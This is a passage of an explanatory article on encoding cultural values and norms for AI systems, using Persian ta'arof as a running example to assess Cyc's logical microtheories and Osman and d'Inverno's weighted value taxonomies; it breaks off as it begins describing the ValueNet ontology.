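# Representing Culturally Diverse Values and Worldviews in AI Systems

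## What has to be represented, and why it is hard to write down

Cultural knowledge is what the members of a society know, value and expect of one another, from how to treat a guest to which plants count as food. Most people learn it by living among others who already have it, but a computer has to get it another way. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics, anthropology and linguistics have tried to supply it by writing norms in logic, measuring values with questionnaires, paraphrasing customs in very simple words and training software on large collections of text. The aim is a formal representation, meaning an encoding with fixed symbols and rules, or fixed quantities, from which a machine can compute answers. The practical need has grown as people in many countries ask AI systems questions with no single right answer worldwide, such as how to disagree with one's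 boss in a meeting.

### Values, norms, worldviews and culture

A value is something that a person or group considers important and uses to judge actions and outcomes, such as hospitality or freedom. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen of research on culture in language technology, adds that people rank their values by importance. Two societies can therefore hold the same values but choose differently when those values conflict.

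A norm is a shared expectation about what one should do in a particular kind of situation. Unlike laws, which the state enforces, people enforce norms through approval and disapproval (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*). Knowing a society's values is not enough to work out its norms. For example, someone may know that a society prizes hospitality but not how many times to offer a guest tea.

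A worldview is the set of categories and basic assumptions through which a group describes what exists and how those things are related. The Betsileo, rice farmers and cattle herders in the highlands of Madagascar, have no single term for "wild edible plants", so Porcher, Carrière and colleagues (2022), in *Growing up in the Betsileo landscape*, had to ask them which non-cultivated food plants they knew. The Betsileo also hold that a person becomes an adult at about forty, after a transition that begins at fourteen, whereas the researchers set the line at eighteen. A yes-or-no field for "adult" in a database builds in one view of adulthood before any customs are entered.

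On culture itself scholars do not agree. A study of plant knowledge in Mexico, *Intracultural Differences in Local Botanical Knowledge and Knowledge Loss*, takes it to be whatever one has to know or believe in order to act acceptably in a community. Liu and colleagues prefer a wider formula that covers collective ideas, shared language and social practices. A Google Research team, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, call the term "complex and contested", decline to settle it, and offer a working vocabulary with three domains:

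- cultural production, or what people make: food, clothes, buildings, art
- behaviour and practices, or what people do: rituals, weddings, festivals, games
- knowledge and values, or what people know, believe and hold dear: moral values, norms, history, idioms, myths, even stereotypes

The team drew the list partly from existing tests of AI systems and partly from anthropology, sociology and linguistics, and present it as illustrative. The division is workable, though a single custom can easily fall into more than one domain. Refusing a cup of tea is behaviour, while knowing that you should refuse it falls under knowledge and values. The team separate the two because testing what a system knows differs from testing what it does. The third domain is the hardest to encode.

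### Ta'arof, a worked example

Ta'arof (also spelled taarof) is a Persian system of ritual politeness. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof* describes the concept as nearly untranslatable and distinguishes two sides of it. One is word choice that raises the other person and lowers the speaker. "I" may become *banda*, "bondsman", and "to give" becomes "to offer" when the speaker gives and "to do a kindness" when the other person does. The other side is gestures and offers, such as letting someone go first through a door or pressing food on a guest, and the refusals that answer them.

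The linguist Sofia Koutlaki recorded dinners, visits and purchases among Iranians in Tehran and London, and interviewed native speakers about these exchanges. *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts* (Koutlaki, 2002) reports that convention requires a person to refuse any offer or invitation at least once, and often more than once, while the person making it insists. In one recording, a man comes on Monday evening, as agreed, to repay money a friend lent him on Saturday. The friend says he does not need the money, swears by God that he does not want it, and takes it after a long struggle. In another, a shopkeeper in Tehran's Central Bazaar refuses payment eight times, at one point saying "by God, without ta'arof". His customers keep thanking him, by which they mean that they will not take the goods for free. Everyone present knows that he will accept the money, and he eventually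 does.

So neither an oath nor an explicit denial of ta'arof settles what a speaker means. Koutlaki remarks that telling a guest not to do ta'arof is just another way of doing it. A ritual offer is not a lie, either. One of her informants has an aunt by marriage who always invites him to stay the night. Both know he must refuse, but they take the invitation as real affection.

Her explanation relies on the idea of face, a person's standing in the eyes of others. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's influential theory of politeness treats an offer as a threat to the hearer's face, because accepting it creates a debt. Koutlaki argues that in Iran, offers and refusals enhance face instead. A shopkeeper who waves away payment both shows his own generosity and honours his customer.

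The wording of an offer may not show whether it is ritual or real. *Iranian Ritual Politeness System* (Izadi, 2020) analyzes, line by line, a doorstep conversation between two close friends. Reza has driven Ali home at eleven at night. Ali invites him in three times, then asks whether Reza's refusals are ta'arof, and only then lets him go. Ali's first word, *befarma*, could also open a genuine invitation, so Reza judges the offer by its circumstances. It is late, nobody has arranged a visit, the women of the house would have to cover their heads or withdraw, and Ali owes him a courtesy for the ride.

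General criteria do not always separate ritual invitations and refusals from genuine ones. CARLA's *Invitations*, a guide from a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, lists five properties of an "ostensible" invitation: the inviter pretends, both sides know it, the invitee plays along, the inviter wavers if asked for confirmation, and the real purpose stays unspoken. The guide adds that someone who does not mean an invitation is unlikely to insist on it, but Ali insists without meaning his. *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian* (Babai Shishavan, 2016) compares ritual and genuine Persian refusals. It found that the features proposed in earlier research were present in the ritual refusals but were not always enough to tell the two kinds apart.

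Native Persian speakers also misjudge ta'arof. Koutlaki heard of guests who left the table half-hungry because their hosts had not insisted enough, and of hosts who wore out guests by insisting after sincere refusals. Between people from different cultures, the misunderstanding can start at the first refusal. In the Los Angeles Times' *In the Persian world of 'ta'arof,' they make offers* (2015), the anthropologist William Beeman remarks that Americans get into difficulty with Iranian guests because they offer tea and the guest says no.

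### Why such knowledge is diffuse

Ta'arof is a good example of diffuse knowledge, which is largely unwritten, depends on context, varies from person to person and has no clear boundaries.

Much of what has to be represented is tacit, in that people can act on it without being able to state it. Koutlaki recorded a mother teaching her three-year-old without stating a rule. He was eating sweets in front of a visitor, and she asked whether he had offered some to "auntie". After thousands of such reminders, a child grows into an adult who knows when to refuse and how often. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025), which introduced a test of ta'arof for language models called TaarofBench, attributes the difficulty of encoding the practice as explicit rules partly to how speakers learn it, which is through years of immersion and correction with little formal instruction.

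What counts as polite also depends on small details of context. In two TaarofBench scenarios, someone at work in Iran offers a colleague a drink. In one, a boss who is getting up for coffee asks whether an employee would like some, and the employee should decline at first. In the other, an employee who has brought a traditional tea to a meeting offers it to the chief executive, who should accept because a refusal could seem disrespectful. Beeman (1986), in *Language, Status, and Power in Iran*, objects to the view that language merely reflects the circumstances in which people talk, and argues that a list of polite variants is not a description until it shows what speakers do with them. A speaker who acts very humble can oblige the other person to behave like a generous superior, which makes a request very hard to refuse. Encyclopaedia Iranica calls this "getting the lower hand". A table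 that matched situations to correct phrases would omit this use of politeness.

Members of one culture know different parts of it. Porcher and colleagues asked 82 Betsileo women, men, girls and boys to list wild food plants. Together they named 117, but their knowledge differed widely by sex and between adults and children. Women knew more about herbaceous plants and men about species found only in Madagascar, which fits the division of labour, since women work near the houses and men take the cattle to distant pastures. Children named non-native species more often than adults did. *Local plant knowledge and its variation among farmer's families* cites a similar pattern from Boumba in Niger, where old people know most about medicinal plants, women about food plants and middle-aged men about fodder. In either place, a record based on one knowledgeable elder would be incomplete.

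People also differ in what they accept, and what they accept changes over time. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, young Iranians complain bitterly about ta'arof but still practise it. Eriksson and colleagues compared everyday norms in 26 societies with answers collected twenty years earlier. They found that people had become more permissive on the whole, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Norms encoded at the time of the earlier study would now be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

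### Four forms of representation

**Logical statements** consist of symbols for things, relations between the things, and rules for drawing conclusions. The smallest unit is a triplet such as Paris, capital of, France. A machine-readable list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them is an ontology, or computer ontology where a reader might think of the branch of philosophy. A rule for ta'arof might look like this:

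offers(a, b, x) → declines_first(b, x)

In words, the rule is that if *a* offers *x* to *b*, then *b* should decline at first. Anyone who learns the notation can read the rule, trace a conclusion back to it and correct it. The rule works for the boss's coffee but not for the chief executive's tea. Adding the condition that *a* must outrank *b* handles both scenarios, but then the rule no longer covers Koutlaki's dinner visits, where friends refuse one another's fruit. Each repair adds a condition that somebody has to think of and define.

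**Numbers on scales** record how much, or how many. Eriksson and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to do each of 15 things, such as laughing, kissing or arguing, in each of ten situations, such as a funeral or a bus ride. Participants answered on a six-point scale, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 to 2.5. For behaviour *b* in situation *x*, the norm of society *c* is then the mean over the *n* people who answered:

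A(x, b, c) = (1/n) · Σᵢ A(x, b, i, c)

Such numbers make it possible to compare societies and decades. The World Values Survey, which repeatedly questions national samples in many countries, yields similar figures on more serious matters. But a mean of zero doesn't show whether everyone is lukewarm or half the country approves and half objects. The number also depends on who answered. In this study, the participants' average age was 27, and more than half were students. Each figure was based on about 54 people on average, and some on only one.

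**Prose** is how ethnographers and encyclopaedias store the same knowledge. It can include hedges, exceptions, anecdotes and reasons. Izadi's explanation of the doorstep conversation is far longer than the conversation itself, and the knowledge is in the explanation. (Anthropologists call an account with this kind of context and interpretation a thick description.) Writers can also say where their account is incomplete. Encyclopaedia Iranica, for example, notes that no exhaustive list of deferential phrases exists, since speakers keep inventing them. The drawback of prose, for a long time, was that a computer could store and search it but infer almost nothing from it.

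A language model stores what it has learned in **the weights of a neural network**, a large web of simple calculations trained to predict text. Training adjusts these weights, often many billions of numbers, until the network's predictions improve. What the model has absorbed about Iran is mixed in with everything else, and no single weight stands for ta'arof. Unlike a list of rules, the model can respond to situations that nobody foresaw. But nobody can read the weights to find out what it has learned about refusing tea, so people have to question the model and judge its answers.

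Triplets suit settled facts better than shifting meanings, so Dev and colleagues suggest combining a graph database, which stores explicit links, with vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related items near one another.

### How to judge an attempt

Four questions help in judging any of these encodings. The first is what it can express. A format that can record "guests refuse tea" may not be able to record "unless they outrank the host", let alone circumstances such as the hour of the night or a ride home.

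A representation of a group's values also has to handle disagreement inside the group. Dev and colleagues want an AI system that describes an Indian breakfast to contrast the parathas of the north with the idli and dosa of the south. Food is the easy case because both descriptions can be true at once, whereas members of a group may be fighting over which norm should hold. They warn that scoring a system on its obedience to the dominant norm can reinforce an oppressive status quo. They see an advantage in writing norms down, because the builders of a system can then override the harmful ones, but this gives the builders a good deal of power.

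Existing databases and language models are cheap sources of cultural content with wide coverage, but they contain only what someone has already digitized, and models also produce false information and repeat stereotypes. Working directly with communities captures customs that were never recorded online, but it is slow, and the result depends on whom one asks, as the Betsileo lists show.

Finally, it is hard to check whether an encoding is right. One can look up the date of a festival, but for conduct, Dev and colleagues ask whether an answer is appropriate instead of whether it is right. Human raters, or a model trained on their ratings, usually judge this, and a panel drawn from the dominant group may approve of whatever matches its own habits. Insiders' judgments do not provide a definitive standard either. TaarofBench takes its expected answers from academic and cultural references, and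 five native speakers reviewed them. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave eleven other native speakers scenarios that called for ta'arof, the speakers' responses matched the expected ones 81.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the participants may have slipped, the answer key may have been wrong, or the situation may have allowed more than one good reply, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

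## Cyc: common sense in logic, with culture as one dimension of context

Cyc is the most sustained attempt to write everyday knowledge down as logical statements. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas, and moved it into his own company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. He wanted to capture knowledge that almost every adult has but rarely states. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

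Few books contain such sentences, since readers would find them confusing or insulting. Lenat also thought that a program needs common sense to read at all, so it could not get its common sense from reading. He planned to have people write the first million or so statements by hand, after which the program could begin to learn from text. By 1995 his team had written about a million, which took roughly a hundred person-years. Cycorp says the first decade cost $100 million.

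*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how Cyc's staff find common-sense knowledge to write down. They take a random piece of text and look for places where the writer relies on the reader's common sense. If a text says that someone led a horse into a barn while its head was still wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. If "head" is changed to "roof", they know that "its" refers to the barn, because barns have roofs. Before entering such a statement, the staff generalize it as far as they can while it still usually holds, so "horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". The method captures some tacit knowledge, because people who could never list what they know about horses notice at once when a reading is silly.

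### Why a single flat store broke down

For the first five years the team put everything into one common pool. Lenat (1998) recalls in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that this became harder as the pool grew. In 1989, when the pool passed 100,000 rules, the team split it into hundreds of contexts.

One problem was contradiction. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper from Cycorp, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) imagine a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and then that vampires don't exist. He is right both times. But in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that holds both claims as plain facts can prove anything.

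The other problem was that rules depended on unstated conditions. Lenat takes the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" and lists more than two dozen conditions it relies on, such as that the person is not a baby, the wind is below hurricane strength, and the rain is not the ammonia rain of Venus. One condition is cultural, that people use umbrellas against rain and not only against sun. The rule is false in some contexts unless all these conditions are included, but including them makes it unreadable.

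Cultural conditions on a rule are easy to miss. In a 1995 article, Lenat proposed using Cyc to catch errors in personnel records. His examples of suspicious entries included an employee hired before birth, which is impossible, and an employee with several spouses at once, which is lawful in many countries. By 2006, Panton and colleagues were citing the one-spouse rule as a statement that needs its context, "modern Western cultures". Lenat judged common knowledge by how universally people agree on it, whether or not it is true, but a team in Texas is not well placed to notice which of its shared assumptions people in other countries don't hold.

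### Truth in a context

The repair was to stop treating statements as simply true. In the notation that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, and R. V. Guha, who built Cyc's first context mechanism, introduced in the early 1990s,

ist(c, p)

means "p is true in context c". Cyc's own word for a context is microtheory. Cycorp's *Microtheory* defines one as a named object that stands for a group of statements with shared assumptions. Stating the assumptions once, for the whole group, keeps each statement short. And because the context has a name, people can make statements about it as well.

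The logician Patrick Hayes set out rules that ist should obey. Three of those in *Context Mereology* (Hayes, 2007) matter here:

- ist(c, p ∧ q) holds exactly when ist(c, p) and ist(c, q) both hold.
- ist(c, p ∧ ¬p) never holds.
- If ist(c, p) holds and d is a part of c, then ist(d, p) holds.

The second rule requires each context to be internally consistent, but none of the three rules requires contexts to be consistent with each other. So "there are vampires" can be true in a Dracula context and false in a real-world one.

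The third rule is a strict form of inheritance. Cyc also has a looser form, written genlMt(d, c), which means "c is a more general context than d". A context for the United States in the 1920s inherits what holds in the context for the twentieth-century United States, unless it contains something to the contrary. Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default in this way. When arguments conflict, Cyc usually follows the more specific one. Lenat and Marcus suppose, for example, that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc then infers that Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, speaks Basque.

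Moving a statement between contexts when neither inherits from the other takes more work. Lenat calls it lifting. If c₁ rests on an assumption *α* that c₂ does not share, the statement has to carry the assumption along:

from ist(c₁, p), infer ist(c₂, α → p)

In one of Lenat's examples, a context about infantry combat assumes that everyone in it is a male soldier and contains the rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. When the rule is lifted into a neutral context, it becomes "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". Beliefs can be lifted in the same way. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult held that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. That is a fact in the cult's context, but in a newspaper's context it becomes "if the cult is right, there is a UFO behind the comet". Cyc can thus represent a worldview in one context without asserting it as fact in all the others.

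### Ta'arof in two microtheories

Contexts allow contradictory norms to share one system. With invented names for the contexts, the rule for ta'arof and a rule for American guests could look like this:

ist(IranianCourtesyMt, offers(a, b, x) → declines_first(b, x))

ist(AmericanCourtesyMt, offers(a, b, x) ∧ wants(b, x) → ¬declines_first(b, x))

The Iranian rule has *b* decline at first, thirsty or not. The American one has *b* say yes straight away to something *b* wants. In a flat store, a single offer of tea to a thirsty guest would produce a contradiction. Here it produces one answer in each context. Both contexts can inherit from a general one about hospitality, where hosts offer guests something to drink. If somebody wants the Iranian rule in that general context, lifting adds the assumption about who is involved:

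ist(HospitalityMt, iranian(a) ∧ iranian(b) ∧ offers(a, b, x) → declines_first(b, x))

Defaults also help with exceptions, such as the chief executive who should accept an employee's tea at once. A narrower context for Iranian business meetings can inherit the general rule but override it when a subordinate has brought something to share. Cyc can print every step behind an answer, so an Iranian reader who disagrees with the answer can find the rule at fault.

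The doorstep conversation between Ali and Reza is much harder. Reza takes Ali's invitation as ritual because of circumstances such as the late hour and the ride home. Each of these can become a condition in a rule, but whoever writes the rule has to think of it beforehand. Some philosophers hold that no finite list of such rules would ever be complete. Lenat's scheme can record what a speaker is doing when he says something untrue, such as lying, making an error, joking or simplifying. A ritual offer is none of these. An engineer could add it as a fifth value, but Cyc would still need rules for telling ritual offers from genuine ones.

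### Culture among the twelve dimensions

By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat proposed to find them by coordinates as well as by name. He and his colleagues wrote down over a hundred ways in which contexts differ, then merged the two most closely related, again and again, until no close pairs remained. That left twelve dimensions:

1. absolute time, such as the 1920s
2. type of time, such as just after eating
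3. absolute place, such as Paris
4. type of place, such as in bed
5. culture, meaning that of the typical actors
6. sophistication and security: who could know this, and who may
7. topic
8. granularity: which details to ignore
9. modality, disposition and epistemology: who believes or wants this
10. argument preference: how to settle conflicts between arguments
11. justification: whether people have proved it, observed it or take it on faith
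12. "Let's": leftover local assumptions

With only ten settings on each dimension, the scheme would distinguish a trillion contexts.

Lenat treats culture as a restriction on the type of agent. mtAgentType(c, t) means that the people in context *c* belong, by default, to culture *t*. He defines culture very broadly, to include groupings by politics, sex, age, religion, region and work, as well as groups such as hackers and quilters. Cultures contain subcultures, which inherit most aspects of the parent culture's code of conduct. Several restrictions can apply to one context, so it can cover people who are Iranian, young and urban. This is more flexible than one label per country, and because culture and place are separate dimensions, the scheme can also represent the Iranians whose ta'arof Koutlaki recorded in London.

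For settings where cultures meet, such as American soldiers in Vietnam, Lenat provides an operator called cultureUnion, which admits members of either culture to the context. It does not determine whose norm applies, although a machine's advice would be most useful in these encounters. When an American offers tea to an Iranian guest, for example, the lifted rule above does not apply because it requires two Iranians, and the union records only that people from both cultures are present.

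Lenat gives culture little more than one page of a 78-page paper, and time ten. For time, he separates what is true throughout a period from what is true at some point in it, and what is true from what is relevant. He also gives each context a shortest moment worth distinguishing and a curve for how quickly its facts go out of date. He gives type of place a similar pair of operators, for "everywhere in" and "somewhere in", but has none for culture that would distinguish "all members" from "some members". He says that most of his remarks about time also apply to other dimensions, but he does not work this out for culture, where the distinction would separate views that members share from views they dispute.

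Hayes defines a weak form of ist, "true somewhere in c", as ¬ist(c, ¬p). In his example of a day's drive through seven states, "I am in Texas" and "I am in Mississippi" are each true at some time that day, but never at the same time. Similarly, "guests refuse the first cup" and "guests accept the first cup" could each be true somewhere in one culture. But a context for what was sometimes true in the 1940s can contain both a statement and its negation, so Lenat warns that Cyc had better not apply most rules of inference inside it. Logic of this kind could represent disagreement within a group, but it would then support few conclusions about the group, and it has no natural way to express how many people are on each side.

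The neglect of culture may reflect how much easier time is to handle. One of Lenat's criteria for a good dimension is that a program can easily compute whether two regions of it overlap. A program can do this for two spans of years by comparing dates, but nobody has a comparable procedure for Iranian culture and urban culture.

The ninth dimension lets a context hold the desires or goals of a person or group, but stating that a group desires everything in a context does not rank those desires. Two societies that prize both hospitality and candour, but in opposite order, would be represented identically. To represent worldviews, a context can carry its own definitions. "Adult" could start at about forty in a Betsileo context and at eighteen in another. But if a more general context contains a rule that adults may marry, the Betsileo context would inherit the rule with its own meaning of "adult",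 and the rule would no longer allow people in their thirties to marry. Lenat notes that a statement may need changes when it moves between contexts, but someone still has to notice that this rule needs them.

### What went wrong with the contexts

Lenat proposed the dimensions because the 1989 mechanism had disappointed him. Lifting took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases, so people gained little from spelling out a context's assumptions, and very few did. The system also missed conclusions. If one context held *p* → *q* and another held *p*, a question asked in a third might never get the answer *q*, because one of the statements could not be lifted that far. Staff also found it hard to decide where a new statement belonged or which context a question came from. Placing a statement could take longer than thinking of it. Careless placement led to wrong answers, and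 people who ignored the mechanism created a few enormous contexts.

That last temptation seems to have persisted. In the mailing-list thread *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (Sowa, 2026), Doug Foxvog, a former ontological architect at Cycorp, confirms that microtheories still exist. But he complains that after he left, the company moved many statements about what kind of thing something is into the most general context. He objects, for example, that Bilbo Baggins is not a hobbit in every possible world.

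With cultures, most of these difficulties get worse. The people who know a norm best are often the least likely to spell out its assumptions, because to them the assumptions go without saying. Placement is harder still. Should the refusal rule go under Iranians, Persian speakers, or Iranians of a certain generation? The year 1998 has a first and a last day that everyone accepts, whereas no authority fixes where Iranian culture ends. A woman who grew up in London with parents from Tehran may refuse tea from her aunt and accept it from a colleague. An agent type either includes her or does not, though Cyc could list her as an exception. (A later project for a care robot, CARESSES, used probabilities instead.)

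Cycorp adds that each assertion sits in exactly one microtheory. A courtesy that two peoples share must therefore be entered twice or placed in a more general context that covers both. Someone has to name that general context and decide who else belongs in it, and some supposed members of "Middle Eastern culture", for example, would dispute the grouping.

The twelve dimensions would have eased some of this. Lenat imagined staff setting sliders and buttons for each new statement, while the program guessed most of the settings from the words used. If a statement mentions a car, for example, its time period must begin after the car was invented. Using these controls would at least make staff ask which culture a rule belongs to, though the controls would not supply the list of cultures to choose from.

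### What became of Cyc

Lenat kept to the idea until his death in 2023. In their essay from that year, he and Marcus call culture an important type of context and hope that making it explicit will reduce miscommunication. They also expect that people will never agree on one set of ethical principles for AI, so they want many contexts, each of which inherits from more general ones and adds revisions. One of the few principles they would never change is that everyone a system affects can inspect its current ethics. Being open to inspection is an advantage of written rules, but it doesn't settle who decides which context a conversation falls under.

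By then Cyc held tens of millions of hand-written statements and about 10,000 named contexts, which had taken some 2,000 person-years to build. CycL, Cyc's logical language, can express nearly anything people say, but drawing conclusions from it by general methods is extremely slow. The team therefore built more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs and kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. The prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off about ten years before the essay. Stating a norm formally therefore does not guarantee that a machine can reason with it.

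Cyc found some practical use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes the company Lucid's work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls the reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed and proprietary. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total cost at $200 million and judges that the project failed, because the breakthrough to general intelligence that Lenat kept predicting never came. That judgment is less decisive for cultural knowledge, since a store of norms can be useful without being intelligent. But while Cyc stays closed, outsiders cannot check how many cultures it covers or how well it covers them.

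Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, and remarks that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognized the plan of encoding it in logic. Lenat eventually proposed that language models translate English sentences into CycL and that Cyc check them. In an early trial with GPT-3, the translation looked nearly right at first glance, but in a question about touching a blue object, it made the date the thing that touched the object. Later, better models can presumably avoid such slips. Under the proposal, Cyc would also have to put each translated statement into its proper context "as automatically as possible", a job that Cyc's staff had found slow and error-prone.

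## Formal models of human values: Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies and the ValueNet ontology

Cyc's contexts can record that a group values both hospitality and candour, but not which it ranks higher. Two later projects model values directly. Nardine Osman, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, and Mark d'Inverno, of Goldsmiths in London, give each value a weight and tie it to something a program can measure. Italian researchers built ValueNet, an ontology that software uses to find values in text. Both projects draw on psychological theories in which all people share a small set of basic values, but cultures rank and apply them differently.

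### The theories behind the models

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as abstract goals that guide people across many situations. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, he began with 36 values that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach had listed in the 1970s. Schwartz derives ten basic values from three universal requirements: people's biological needs, the coordination of social life, and the survival of groups. The ten are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one sees often) and universalism (care for all people and for nature).

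Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values express similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who pursues power is likely to act against universalism, and someone who pursues novelty is likely to act against tradition. In a laboratory game, 90 students in Israel chose whether to give up a little money so that a partner would gain more. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the groups with other combinations of high and low ratings. Predicting cooperation therefore requires knowing how much a person values power as well as benevolence.

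Schwartz's first questionnaire asks people to rate more than fifty items, such as equality and pleasure, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Each basic value's score is the average rating of its items. Schwartz reports evidence for the circle in samples from 67 nations, and concludes that people everywhere recognize the same ten values and feel the same tensions between them, even when they rank the values differently.

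Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists, deals more narrowly with right and wrong. De Giorgis and Gangemi (2023), in *That's All Folks*, summarize a version with six foundations, each paired with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and liberty and oppression. In this theory, every culture has a notion of degradation, but the acts that count as degrading vary by place and period. Borrowing terms from logic, De Giorgis and Gangemi call the foundations universal in intension (what the concept means) and cultural in extension (which cases fall under it).

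### From a label to something a program can check

A program cannot act on the bare word "fairness". Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, therefore represent a value as a taxonomy with three parts:

V = (N, E, I)

*N* is a set of nodes, which are either labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", or properties, which are conditions that a program can check against the state of the world. *E* is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones. A node can have several parents, so "equal treatment" may fall under both equality and social justice, but properties are always at the bottom. *I* gives a node its importance or leaves it undefined. In their examples, importance runs from −1 for something the holder opposes, through 0 for indifference, to 1 for something of utmost importance. Since an arrow only means "more general than", the graph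 cannot record the oppositions in Schwartz's circle.

Their running example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. Single parents in Barcelona took fairness to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. That definition did not suit a community that supports older people, which wanted its older members to ask freely and took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The fairness taxonomy gained a second branch, with a property that compares the actual distribution of tasks with an even one.

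Members of a community discuss the labels, but engineers write the properties, and the members may not notice a mistake in them. For example, the printed formula for balanced give and take requires the ratio of a member's requests to offers to be greater than 1. People who ask for more than they offer meet this condition, which is what the parents wanted to prevent. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), a longer account of the model, contains the same formula. Because the definition is explicit, a reader can at least catch the mistake.

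The importance of a parent node must be an average of the importance of its children. If a parent has importance 0.5 and one of its two children has 0.8, a program can calculate that the other has 0.2, so people don't have to supply every number. But averaging loses information. A group that strongly values one form of respect (1) and strongly opposes another (−1) gets 0 for respect as a whole, the same as a group that doesn't care about respect.

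A context changes the weights and leaves the nodes and arrows alone:

V_c = (N, E, I_c)

For the community that supports older people, the give-and-take properties get weight 0 and the even-division property gets 0.9. If a new context needs a new node, someone first adds it to the general taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno leave to future work how a system would obtain the weights for an unfamiliar context.

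The last step measures how well a behaviour fits the value. Let sd(e, p) be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the behaviour of *e* satisfies property *p*. Here *e* can be a person, a program or a whole community. With *n* properties, the formula is

alignment(e, V_c) = (1/n) · Σₚ I_c(p) · sd(e, p)

In one example, a community satisfies the give-and-take property, which has a weight of 1, to degree 0.5, and the even-division property, which has a weight of 0.5, to degree 0.9. The community's alignment with fairness is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

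### Two meanings of "respect"

Suppose two groups, A and B, both value respect. In A, a respectful host offers food again after a guest refuses it, while in B, a respectful host accepts the refusal. Both groups also like hosts to serve the oldest guest first, but A cares about this more. One evening, a host repeats the offer after eight of ten refusals and serves the oldest guest first at two of four courses.

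| Property | Degree satisfied | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host repeats the offer after a refusal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Host drops the offer after a refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Host serves the oldest guest first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Osman and d'Inverno leave properties with zero weight out of their own calculation. Doing the same here gives

A: (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.51

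B: (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.13

So the same conduct is fairly respectful by A's standard and barely respectful by B's. A second host, who repeats the offer after only one refusal in ten but serves in the same order, would score about 0.20 in A and 0.41 in B.

The first host's score in A (0.51) and the second's in B (0.41) cannot be compared directly, because the two scales have different maximums. Osman and d'Inverno call their formula a weighted average, but it divides by the number of properties instead of the sum of the weights, so a perfect host would score 0.75 in A and only 0.5 in B. Dividing by the sum of the weights reverses the order, giving the first host 0.68 in A and the second 0.82 in B. The formula also lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. A host in A who never repeats an offer but always serves the oldest guest first still scores 0.3,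 although people there might simply call him rude.

The degrees of satisfaction are a bigger problem than the weights. If A is anything like Iran, its members would not consider it respectful for a host to keep insisting after a sincere refusal, but the first property counts this in the host's favour. "Repeats the offer after a ritual refusal" would be a better property, but, as with Cyc's rules, a program must first tell ritual refusals from sincere ones. Osman and d'Inverno assume that the degrees of satisfaction are available. Their taxonomy can organize what people know about ta'arof, but somebody still has to specify how to judge whether an action satisfies a property, which is hard to write down.

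The model does specify whose values each taxonomy represents, either an individual's or a collective's, and a collective can be as large as a culture. It also has a notation for what one individual or collective believes about another's values, so it could represent an American guest's mistaken idea of what an Iranian host cares about. A collective's taxonomy describes the group as a whole, and individual members may not share it. Osman and d'Inverno mention votes, elected boards and negotiation as ways for a group to settle on a taxonomy, but do not choose between them.

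### ValueNet: values as kinds of situation

ValueNet treats a value as a frame and has no weights. "Frame" is the linguist Charles Fillmore's term for the typical scene against which people understand a word. *Explainable Moral Values* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "victim", which makes sense only if someone has suffered harm. In each case, particular people and things fill the frame's roles, such as agent, victim and beneficiary.

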